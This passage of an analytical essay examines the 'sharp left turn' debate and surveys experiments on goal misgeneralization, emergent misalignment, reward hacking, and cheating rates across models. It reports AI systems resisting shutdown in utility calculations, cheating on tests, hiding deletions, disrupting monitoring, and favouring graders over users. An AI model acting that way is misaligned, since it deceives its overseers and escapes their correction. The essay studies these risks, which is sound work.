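It is less clear how far that sense extends. Developers can train a model on thousands of problems with checkable answers, but the model may learn good judgment only about problems of that kind. Byrnes had heard that early reasoning models got better at new science problems but slightly worse at poetry. That evidence is old and second-hand, but the question is still open. In Mowshowitz's post, Yudkowsky says that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He finds this alarming because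 AI research is one of those things. But he is distinguishing fields with tests from fields without them, which is nearly the same distinction Byrnes makes.

Lean also helps models accumulate knowledge. Byrnes complained that models did not permanently keep what they worked out and discard what turned out to be wrong. A library of proofs checked in Lean does both without any change to the model's weights, and a later model can build on it. An AI that runs a business can keep notes too, but no program can check whether the lessons in them are true.

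The Riemann result raises a different problem for Byrnes, who predicted that language models would help people find the new kind of AI only in the way that search engines and other research tools do. Claude is much harder to see that way after November 2026. If language models find the missing core themselves, its discovery will be part of the automation of AI research, which he hoped to keep separate from it. Byrnes anticipated this objection and said he wasn't sure he cared, because he was worried about the world after the discovery.

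He also used the hypothesis as a model for a simple but hidden idea, and that comparison has not held up so far either. According to Torres, written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The comparison may still turn out to fit, because Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the proof enormously, and Rubinstein lists a check of a shortened version only five days after the announcement.

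### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Four days after the Riemann announcement, researchers at Google published a test on which the same generation of models made absurd-looking mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 easy questions in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

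The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 percent when a model had to be right across repeated tries and every variant in a family of questions. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best of them, at 92.4 percent.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since someone who is right 97 percent of the time gets four independent questions all right only 89 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose original questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once, so the scores don't describe easy questions in general. But the models are still unreliable, which matters in long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

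Vision accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set harder vision tasks, such as counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, answered 9 of 85 questions correctly, and Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and programming, answered 3. Those models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

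How much these mistakes count against a common core depends on their cause. A brilliant person with poor eyesight would also miscount mugs. If the model loses detail when it converts an image into numbers, it can't recover that detail by reasoning, but its reasoning could still be fully general. Repeated failures on simple text would be stronger evidence against a common core, since these models handle text best, but Kelly and colleagues found fewer of those.

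The results are a bigger problem for anyone who infers broad ability from a few impressive successes. In people, a hard skill is good evidence of an easy one, since someone who can prove deep theorems can almost certainly count mugs. But some models are superhuman in number theory and unreliable with neon signs, which is the uneven profile that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes. Still, a system can be dangerous without every human skill, since an AI that could design a virus would be nearly as dangerous even if it were bad at counting loops.

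### Four ways to read the evidence

On one reading, language models have already crossed the threshold and no turn followed. Chen and colleagues' definition supports this, and it would count heavily against the 2022 argument, since Soares expected generality to bring both world-threatening power and a failure of alignment. His natural reply is that he meant intelligence general enough to be dangerous, so a system that doesn't threaten the world hasn't crossed the threshold, but this makes the link between the threshold and danger true by definition. He had said that passing certain thresholds without a turn might change his mind, but he never named them.

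Byrnes thinks the threshold still lies ahead and that language models may never reach it. If he is right, the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence about the systems that will matter, and the 2022 argument is almost unaffected. Progress in language models would not support the argument either, because they would not be approaching the threshold, but Byrnes has made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

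Models may instead be crossing the threshold gradually. They have each ingredient of discovery to some degree, and people supply what is missing, as Alpöge did when he chose where to apply the two ideas. Soares's first premise would then come true slowly. Developers would have years to test whether alignment holds in partly general systems, though they might waste that time.

If Pope is right, there is no threshold to cross, because AIs gain skills field by field, as they get data and feedback for each. That would mostly undercut Soares's second premise, that an AI won't need explicit training in its most dangerous skills, because a dangerous skill would more often be one that somebody had chosen to train.

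The record up to December 2026 fits a gradual crossing best. Models make some discoveries without help, which counts against the view that they lack the core altogether. Their abilities are also too uneven to fit a threshold that brings competence in every field at once. Pope's view fits almost as well, because the most impressive results come from mathematics, where feedback is perfect and data is easy to generate.

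Two experiments could distinguish between the readings better than another broad exam. In one, developers would remove a whole field from the training data of a series of models, then give each model a textbook on that field and time how long it takes to become competent. In the other, a group of AIs would do mathematics in ordinary language for a month without Lean, and researchers would then use Lean to check how much was right. This is Byrnes's thought experiment about mathematicians locked in a building, with Lean added to check the results. The test is demanding because errors compound. If 2 percent of the group's results are wrong and a new theorem depends on 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are right is about 36 percent.

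| Reading | Learning a field left out of training | A month of mathematics without a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Already crossed | Current models learn quickly | Results stay sound and get deeper |
| Not yet crossed | Slow, until a new kind of system is fast in every field | Errors take over, until a new kind of system arrives |
| Crossing gradually | Each model is somewhat faster than the last | Each model gets further before errors take over |
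| No threshold | Slow until developers supply data or feedback | Sound in mathematics, but not in fields without similar training |

Removing a field completely from the training data is difficult, since traces of chemistry turn up even in cookbooks and crime novels, and training large models just for a test is expensive. Byrnes's company test avoids both problems. A pass would refute his claim about language models, but even before one passes, researchers could give successive models the same business to run and count how often a person has to step in. A small drop with each release would suggest a gradual crossing, while a drop from hundreds of interventions to almost none in a single release would suggest a threshold.

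## Why alignment is expected not to carry over

On Soares's account, a general AI is dangerous only if its good behaviour fails to spread as widely as its skills. When Yudkowsky writes that capabilities generalize further than alignment, he does not mean that honesty is useful in fewer situations than arithmetic. His claim is about what training produces by default, and the argument for it has three steps:

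1. Reality corrects false beliefs and bad plans in every domain, so many kinds of training lead to the same general skills.
2. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matched the training signal only on the cases tested.
3. A more capable system has reasons of its own to avoid shutdown and correction, so a wrong goal tends to persist.

### Beliefs, plans and goals

An idealised planner picks the action a with the highest value of

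Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is how likely the planner thinks an outcome is if it takes that action, and U(o) is how much it wants that outcome. Neither people nor neural networks work exactly like this, but the formula separates what the world corrects from what it doesn't. If P is wrong, events will surprise the planner. If it searches badly through the possible actions, its plans will fail. But no event can show that U is wrong, because U is not a claim about the world.

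*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions but not at goals that merely fit the test cases. Suppose a false belief makes each observation 10 percent less likely than the true belief does. After 100 observations, the odds in favour of the false belief have fallen by a factor of about 38,000 (1/0.9^100). Now suppose that two goals, being helpful and looking helpful, lead to the same behaviour on every training example. Each example is then equally likely under either goal, so no number of examples changes the odds. To distinguish the two goals, developers have to think of a case in which they lead to different behaviour and score it correctly.

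*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the company Goodfire AI, illustrates the difference with two flaws in training data. In one, a model learns that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When it later uses a wrong logarithm to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the results make no sense, so it can trace the error and stop relying on the pattern. In the other, a model learns to value both acting nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but it can judge it only by its other desires, so it might decide to drop either the dependence or the niceness.

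Soares makes the same point with the analogy of an attractor well. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. He thinks training in many different environments similarly pushes AI systems towards accurate beliefs and effective plans, because a simple logical structure underlies both, as the laws of arithmetic underlie every fact about adding apples. In his view, this also explains how natural selection could produce general intelligence without foresight. But a system at the bottom of the bowl could have almost any goal, and no second bowl leads to the goals its developers prefer.

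Developers' feedback acts on the goal throughout training, so "nothing corrects the goal" is too strong. The contrast remains because feedback on goals has to come from people, and is only as good as their judgement. The Goodfire post argues that even careful developers will often reward the wrong thing. For example, an AI with human-like empathy might spend time wondering whether it should be doing ten million calculus problems, and lose out to a less human-like AI that just does them. Mistakes in training for skills are less harmful. A company that meant to train a model on weather data but accidentally used Spanish Wikipedia would still get a more knowledgeable model.

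A desire to have the values the developers intended could supply the missing correction. An AI with that desire would treat a mismatch between its values and the intended ones as an error, and would look for it as it looks for a wrong logarithm. The Goodfire post accepts this but replies that developers would first have to instil the desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's decisions. That is a fair reply, though the desire might not need to be perfect. If it made the AI report its own flaws, developers could use the reports to improve it. The second step of the argument is weakest here, because it needs a reason to think training will miss this fairly small target.

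### The incentive to resist correction

Soares's third step concerns conflicts between trained habits and the AI's other aims. Suppose an AI values finishing its task at 100 and being off at 0, and training has given it a reluctance to resist its operators that lowers the value of resisting by 20. If it thinks it could avoid shutdown with probability p, resisting is worth 100p − 20, so it resists whenever p is above 20 percent. In early tests p is close to zero and the AI always complies. When it later becomes more capable and p rises to 50 percent, it resists, although neither its goal nor its reluctance has changed.

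If the reluctance counted for 200, the AI would never resist, and the early tests could not distinguish the two cases. So the step depends on how heavily training weights obedience, and on whether the AI has aims that staying on would help it achieve. An AI that cared only about its current conversation would gain little from staying on after it ended.

Soares expects the habits to disappear, as old errors of arithmetic did once people developed a proper theory. The comparison is not very good, because an AI's strong wish to obey is not a mistake by its own standards, as a wrong sum is for anyone who wants right answers. If goals are a free parameter, becoming smarter does not by itself rule out a goal of deferring to people. Soares would answer that developers also want the AI to achieve difficult things, and that deference will repeatedly conflict with those aims. This is a reason to expect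 constant pressure on the AI's obedience, but it does not show that the AI will stop obeying.

### The evidence from contraception

The argument's main example of a goal failing to carry over is human reproduction. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these led to surviving offspring. Humans later became able to reason about inclusive genetic fitness, which those ancestors could not do, but they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented contraception. Soares observes that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not eager to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

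Soares (2022), in *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers*, tests the title's claim with two hypothetical offers. The first would replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. The second would kill the person and use the same atoms to build something that spreads the person's genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximizer would accept both offers, but hardly anyone would. Soares also points out that parents would probably go on loving their children if the children gave up their DNA and moved to silicon.

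He separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first, which he hopes nobody disputes, is that humans are not literally trying to maximize fitness. The second, which he admits is more controversial, is that the future would go badly if an AI cared about human good only in the way that humans care about fitness. He believes the second because small mismatches become large when a system pursues its aims to extremes.

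#### Whether selection had a target

Sotala (2023) argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that fitness was never the target of natural selection. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, whatever the trait is. For example, some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote. While they are rare, they kill their rivals and spread. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that stop making it. The antidote then becomes a waste too, and after it disappears the toxin is useful again. "Selection for fitness" therefore describes selection for opposite traits at different times. AlphaGo, by contrast, was rewarded for winning throughout its training. Sotala concludes that an AI trained consistently towards one goal should stay much closer to it than humans have stayed to fitness.

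Sotala also thinks contraception is a poor example of a break with the past. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants, and family size has tended to follow the economic value of children. Most people still want children and most of the other things their ancestors wanted.

A commenter replied that some drives are too abstract for this to be reassuring. The drive to breathe more or less specifies an action, but curiosity and the fear of death leave the brain to work out what to do. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people then eradicated smallpox with methods no ancestor had used, without acquiring any new drive. Sotala agreed that old drives can produce very new behaviour, but doubted that this counts as a sharp left turn. People in the distant past also hated disease and would probably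 have welcomed its eradication. If an AI carried its values into new situations in that way, its developers would usually be happy.

Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument, that an AI's behaviour may drift by an unknown amount under new conditions, but rejects the strong version, that human history shows the drift will be catastrophic by default. His objection weakens the evidence for the second step more than the step itself, because it shows that humans are a poor guide to how far a goal will drift when training had a steady target. But a steady target isn't enough on its own. The rules of Go define a win in every possible position, so developers never have to worry about a position that only looks like a win, but nobody has such a definition of helpfulness.

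#### Whether humans failed the test

Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison with natural selection but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) frames alignment as a relation between an outer optimizer and the minds it produces. If the right measure is the number of copies of a species' genes, humans are enormously successful, with a population of over eight billion. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell calls humanity an excellent example of "inner alignment success". Katja Grace takes a similar view in a 2024 essay, which Byrnes summarises. She argues that people still want and have children, and that the result could look very good by natural selection's standard if their descendants settle other planets.

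This is a reasonable challenge, because developers care about results. An AI that reliably made people's lives better would be a success even if it never thought about human welfare. But a large population is partly a measure of capability. Humans are numerous because they farm and make medicines, which is weak evidence of what they would choose if reproduction conflicted with their other aims. As Byrnes notes, most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population stable. At 1.5, each generation would be about 71 percent as large as the one before, and about 3.5 percent of the population would remain after ten generations. Selection might well reverse such a fall, since people who want large families leave more descendants. Selection, the outer optimizer, would then still be correcting humans, whereas Soares fears that developers will be unable to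 correct their AI.

Cannell and Grace therefore challenge the claim that a mismatch in goals leads to disaster. People plainly don't aim at fitness, so there is still a mismatch. But humans have so far not done badly in terms of fitness, so human history is not a clear precedent for catastrophe.

#### Whether modern people are the same system

A failure under distribution shift requires an already trained system to meet a new environment, and Pope objects that this didn't happen to humans. Every brain learns from birth, from the rewards and surprises around it. On this view, a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are two separate training runs of a similar design, so the differences between them don't show how a trained system would behave in a new environment.

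He is right that the analogy fits poorly with a language model whose weights stay fixed after training, but it fits better with an AI that keeps learning while in use. Human innate drives work rather like a reward function that stayed the same while people's surroundings changed. The same liking for sugar produces different adults in a world full of ice cream. Developers could have this problem if they kept one reward signal while an AI learned in settings they hadn't considered.

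Pope expects existing alignment methods to keep working through most advances in AI. He lists eight methods, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent improvements in capability, and doubts that any of the improvements interferes catastrophically with any of the methods. This prediction is useful because researchers can test each pair. But each improvement on his list is fairly modest engineering, such as a better optimizer or a way to train on cheaper hardware. Soares could agree with Pope about all of them and still expect trouble from a larger change.

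Carlsmith, a philosopher, points out a difference that seems more damaging to the analogy. Natural selection could not have made early humans care about inclusive genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean from human writing, early in their training. Learning these concepts doesn't make a model care about them, but it gives developers concepts they can try to train the model to care about.

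### Millidge's reversal

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, draws a much more optimistic conclusion from what language models learn about human values. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge (2024) argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so an AI's grasp of what people want should extend beyond what it can do. Byrnes gives the example that he does not know how to make a super-plague but firmly believes that nobody should make one.

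Some of Millidge's evidence comes from ordinary practice. Developers who train an AI on human feedback often use a reward model, a network that scores the AI's answers. This network is often a small addition to a large language model, and training it takes much less effort than training the skills themselves. People also write about their values constantly, so a model learns a great deal about those values while learning to predict text, with little extra effort. Children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they are good at getting it. In mathematics, checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

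He adds that an AI that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad, and will usually lose little by being cautious. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to handle, because an agent has to explore in the right places and allow for what might go wrong.

These arguments address the second step. If information about goals is plentiful and values are fairly simple to learn, developers may be able to set a system's goals without a natural force to help them. But judging something is sometimes harder than producing it. For example, it can be harder to confirm that a large program has no security holes than to write it, and deciding whether a plan will have good effects over fifty years may be a similar problem.

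Millidge also concedes that an AI may find a reward model's mistakes if it optimizes directly against it. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand. That is an excellent record on plans chosen at random. But if an AI tries 1,000 different bad plans, and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 percent

With 10,000 plans it is above 99.99 percent. A judge therefore has to be much more reliable when a capable system is searching for the plan that scores best, which is when the sharp left turn is supposed to matter.

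An AI could also understand what people want without being motivated to act on it. Soares never predicted that AI systems would fail to understand what people want. In a footnote to his 2022 post, he says that chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, but that this gives no reason to think smarter chimpanzees would be more willing than smarter squirrels to give up hunger for the sake of genetic fitness. Millidge's evidence about moral judgement mostly supports the view that an AI will know what people value. He considers it trivial to make an explicit planner pursue a given goal, but says he does not fully understand how to instil values in a system that also acts on habits learned from reward, as most real systems do. The second step therefore still stands in a narrower form, in which the difficulty is getting good moral judgement to guide the AI's choices and keep guiding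 them.

### The designer who went away

Byrnes tries to explain how Millidge and Yudkowsky could both be right. He replaces natural selection with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, so that they learn to avoid injury because it hurts, find sweet food rewarding when they are hungry, and explore because they like novelty. She tests the design in the Africa of that time, makes some adjustments, sees that it works, and leaves.

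Natural selection gave humans drives that promoted fitness in the ancestral environment without making them care about fitness itself. Those drives still work. Taste receptors still detect sugar, and most people still like having sex. But humans have invented new things to choose from, and their drives respond to many of them in ways that did not arise in the ancestral environment. People now explore imaginary landscapes in video games, take drugs to suppress an appetite they dislike, and take contraceptive drugs to prevent pregnancy. Their lack of concern for fitness mattered more as they gained more control over their surroundings.

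Ev is a better stand-in for an AI developer than natural selection is, because she plans ahead and writes a reward function, and each human learns within a lifetime, as an AI does in training. Pope's objection is therefore weaker against this analogy. Byrnes's point is only that Ev would be surprised by how humans turned out. Cannell's question of whether they turned out well can't be answered for Ev, since she is fictional and many different intentions would have led her to the same design.

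He calls what happened to Ev a self-generated distribution shift. Other species surprise a designer mainly when something outside them changes, such as the climate. Humans changed their own situation by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Their skills kept pace because experiments and logic work as well in biotechnology as they did in toolmaking. Nothing comparable kept their desires in line with Ev's, since no experiment could show that eating ice cream was a mistake by her standards.

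The two theses then apply under different conditions. Millidge's holds while people stay involved, because supervisors who discover something together with an AI can say what they think of the new possibilities before the AI acts on them. Yudkowsky's becomes plausible when an AI goes through many rounds of discovery alone. Unlike Ev, who was away for 100,000 years, developers can stay present during those rounds.

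Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects requirements for people to understand an AI's ideas to go away. An AI that has to wait for a person to understand every idea is much less useful than one that doesn't, just as a chief executive who needed approval for each new thought couldn't run a company well. Tests before release would help, but he doubts they could give much confidence, because he has seen plenty of human behaviour, including his own from the inside, and is still radically unsure what humanity will be like in the far future.

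Good motives might also survive without supervision. An AI could apply its inventiveness only to the problem it was given and never to its own desires. Byrnes considers this neither safe by default nor hopeless, and thinks it depends on how the AI gained the ability to make discoveries by itself. Developers could also tie the AI's motives to a concept it has learned, which Ev could not do. One commenter on his post thought this would help a lot, because concepts carry over to new situations better than simple sensory signals do. A sweetness detector responds to cola, but someone who wants to eat nourishing food can work out that cola isn't what they want. Byrnes says only that such plans are not certain to fail. His last option is to stop trying to predict the outcome, give AIs social and moral drives that people approve of, and accept whatever the AIs come to want, as each generation does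 with the next.

His account keeps the first two steps but makes the conclusion conditional. Whether alignment carries over depends less on how general an AI is than on how much new ground it covers between human checks, which developers can measure and partly control. A gradual increase in generality would therefore not be safe in itself if people gradually stopped checking.

### How human-like the motives must be

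Everyone in the dispute over Ev assumes that surprising motives would be dangerous. Carlsmith questions this in a late 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, that partly reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He finds it quite plausible that current methods produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives, and he accepts that if a superintelligence pursued a slightly wrong goal for the long-term future as hard as it could, the result would be roughly worthless to people. But he argues that developers need only an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, which Yudkowsky calls corrigible. They don't need one they could trust to pursue a goal for the long-term future that hard, which Yudkowsky calls a sovereign.

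The difference matters because a rule about actions tolerates more error than a goal for the distant future. Such a goal gives an AI a reason to gain power, and pursuing it to an extreme magnifies any flaw in it. A rule works more like a filter. An honest person rules out lies and then decides on other grounds, without looking for the most honest thing they could do.

Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI's motive is alien, but schmonesty may still rule out every lie the AI would need to tell to take over. He compares this to image classifiers, which recognise cats in a rather inhuman way. Specially designed pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool the classifiers, but they still get most new photographs of cats right.

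Carlsmith also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares pay too little attention to two other factors in an AI's decision. Besides how much the AI wants power and how averse it is to the means of getting it, he considers how much it dislikes a failed attempt and how satisfied it is with the best permitted option. The AI in the earlier example values its task at 100 and has a reluctance of 20. If it also values a failed attempt at −60 and permitted work at 10, then at a 50 percent chance of success, rebellion is worth 50 − 30 − 20 = 0. That is less than 10, so the AI obeys. At 90 percent, rebellion is worth 90 − 6 − 20 = 64, so the AI rebels. Developers can therefore make an AI safer by limiting its opportunities as well as by improving its motives. Carlsmith thinks the book tends to assume that success would be nearly certain, in which case even a little ambition would be enough for an AI to rebel.

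He mainly criticizes the third step and the unstated assumption that a goal has to be exactly right. His argument works best for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help researchers find better methods before anyone builds a superintelligence. He lists several ways it could still fail. An AI told to make money and not to lie might find a way to seize power without lying. It might give the rule against lying too little weight, or so much that the AI becomes useless. It might only be pretending to follow the rule. And its concept of lying might stop working once it understood the world in different terms.

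The comparison with cat pictures is weakest for the first of these problems. A planner whose goal is to make money searches for profitable plans that pass its filter, whereas ordinary photographers don't search for cats that a classifier will miss. With enough plans to choose from, the planner will find the filter's mistakes, just as it would find the mistakes of Millidge's judge. Limiting the AI's options reduces this danger, but that becomes harder as the AI becomes more capable.

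Soares claimed that alignment would predictably fail, but that doesn't follow, because these objections leave too many ways for it to hold. The asymmetry he describes between skills and goals still gives developers good reason not to assume that alignment will hold. According to Carlsmith, the pessimists have offered some rather underdeveloped arguments that human values are fragile, but no similar arguments that corrigibility is. They would have to show that a small, unnoticed difference in an AI's rules usually leads to an attempt to seize power rather than just to odd behaviour. He suggests studying this directly by training an AI to choose acceptable options in one range of situations and then seeing what it chooses in others.

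## What experiments show about alignment as models grow more capable

Researchers have already run simple versions of the experiment Carlsmith suggests. They train a system in one range of situations, move it to another, and check whether its abilities and its intended behaviour both carry over. If only the abilities carried over, that would be a small-scale instance of the sharp left turn. Nobody has staged a close match, in which the system also becomes much more capable in between and misbehaves because of it.

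### A coin in the wrong place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations, using agents that learned to play simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and scores only by getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

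This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Rohin Shah and colleagues described another case in 2022. Their agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and lost points.

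In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score on every original training level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. Those were the only levels on which the two goals led to different results.

Another game is closer to what worries Soares. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. There the agent treated keys as a goal in themselves, routinely collecting all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

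Developers can reduce goal misgeneralization by changing the training objective. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1 percent of the average score, and training may never correct so small a loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that minimizes the largest regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. Under this objective, a large loss on one level matters even if that level is rare. In simple grid worlds, methods based on regret resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. They also require developers to generate a level that exposes the wrong goal and score it correctly, which is much harder when the intended goal is helpfulness than when it is reaching a coin.

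None of these agents became more capable when its surroundings changed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how greater capability could do harm in an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. A better model of the world normally helps the agent generalize, because it makes the agent more competent in unfamiliar places. But if its model of reward is wrong, the agent uses that competence to plan towards the wrong goal.

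### Narrow training with broad effects

In language models, researchers have mostly studied whether bad training in one area makes a model worse in others. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared, although the code was just as insecure.

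So the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code, not just a coding habit. This fits poorly with Soares's picture of good behaviour as a set of shallow habits, since training on code shouldn't change unrelated habits. If bad conduct can spread this widely from a narrow cause, good conduct might too. But a small mistake in training could also do far more damage than developers expect.

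Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, can spread in a similar way. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after GPT-4.1 learned to cheat on low-harm tasks, its rate of cheating on other tasks rose from 28 to 78 percent.

Anthropic tested a more realistic route to misalignment in November 2025. It trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks of the sort it uses to train its products. The model's misalignment rose on all six evaluations at about the point when it began to cheat successfully in more than 2 percent of attempts. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review published by MIRI, lists deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research among the results. Training on human feedback then removed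 the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only chats would have thought the problem was solved.

A better remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed. It could then cheat without disobeying anyone, and its other behaviour changed much less. That fits Betley's result with the security class. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why the remedy works and that later research has found gaps in it.

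These studies show that alignment can fail broadly while a model's skills stay intact. But in each case the cause was new training that rewarded or demonstrated bad conduct, not an increase in the model's generality.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Behaviour can also change a lot without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all running models with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified.

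When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent of them cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Rejecting the cheat reduced the copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

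According to Vaid, the "accepted" label may work as permission, or the record may simply supply a method that passes the test. Both explanations seem to matter. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission makes a difference, but most agents still used a method they knew an auditor had penalized.

Models differed a great deal. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for the newer gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5 percent, which is still far below the other models' rates. Low cheating may not be a fixed trait of Anthropic's models, because another team found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often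 than GPT-5.5.

As in Soares's story about OpenMind, tests in one setting gave a misleading picture of another. Anyone who had tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have expected few problems in a team. But the difference between the two settings was the presence of other agents, not a change in ability. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary work.

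### Successive models on the same tests

The most direct way to see whether alignment weakens as ability grows is to give several generations of models the same test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test like this that measures how often AI agents cheat. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Some of the scores below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

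| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The strongest models are near the top of this table, the opposite of what we would see if more ability always meant worse behaviour. The clearest comparison within one family is between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The newer model's 95 percent interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, well below the older model's score. But even a low rate matters for agents that do many tasks. An agent with a 0.8 percent chance of cheating on each task would have about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks.

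The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no such improvement in July 2026. It tested five models on hacking tasks with strict limits on what they were allowed to attack. Across three successive OpenAI models, the share of runs with attempted cheating fell from 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 to 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, then rose slightly to 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the others had about as many, chance could easily explain the differences. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with ability and suggests that training details matter a great deal. The true rates may be higher, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

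Rogero found the same disagreement across other studies. In a study by the coding company Cursor, more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's. More capable models also cheated more on ImpossibleBench, the source of Vaid's problems, except for Claude models. On SpecBench, a test of long programming tasks, more capable models cheated less. MIRI has argued for years that alignment will fail as AI advances, which makes its own review's finding of mixed results somewhat more credible.

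A model's cheating rate may fall without any improvement in its motives, because a more capable model gets stuck less often. Suppose a model gets stuck on 40 percent of tasks and cheats on half of those, for an overall rate of 20 percent. If its successor gets stuck on only 4 percent and is just as willing to cheat, the rate falls to 2 percent. Rogero reports that some models that behave well on standard tasks start cheating on harder versions. Vaid's problems avoid this difficulty because no honest solution could pass the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record on them is therefore better evidence of good conduct than a low cheating rate on tasks it can solve.

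At least one study followed a single model, OpenAI's o3, through training. OpenAI and the research group Apollo tested what o3 did when a user's instructions conflicted with what it believed the grader would reward. According to Rogero's summary, o3 favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as training went on. This trend is a worse sign for alignment than a high rate of cheating on one test, because it suggests that the training that improved o3's skills also led it to give less weight to what people had asked for.

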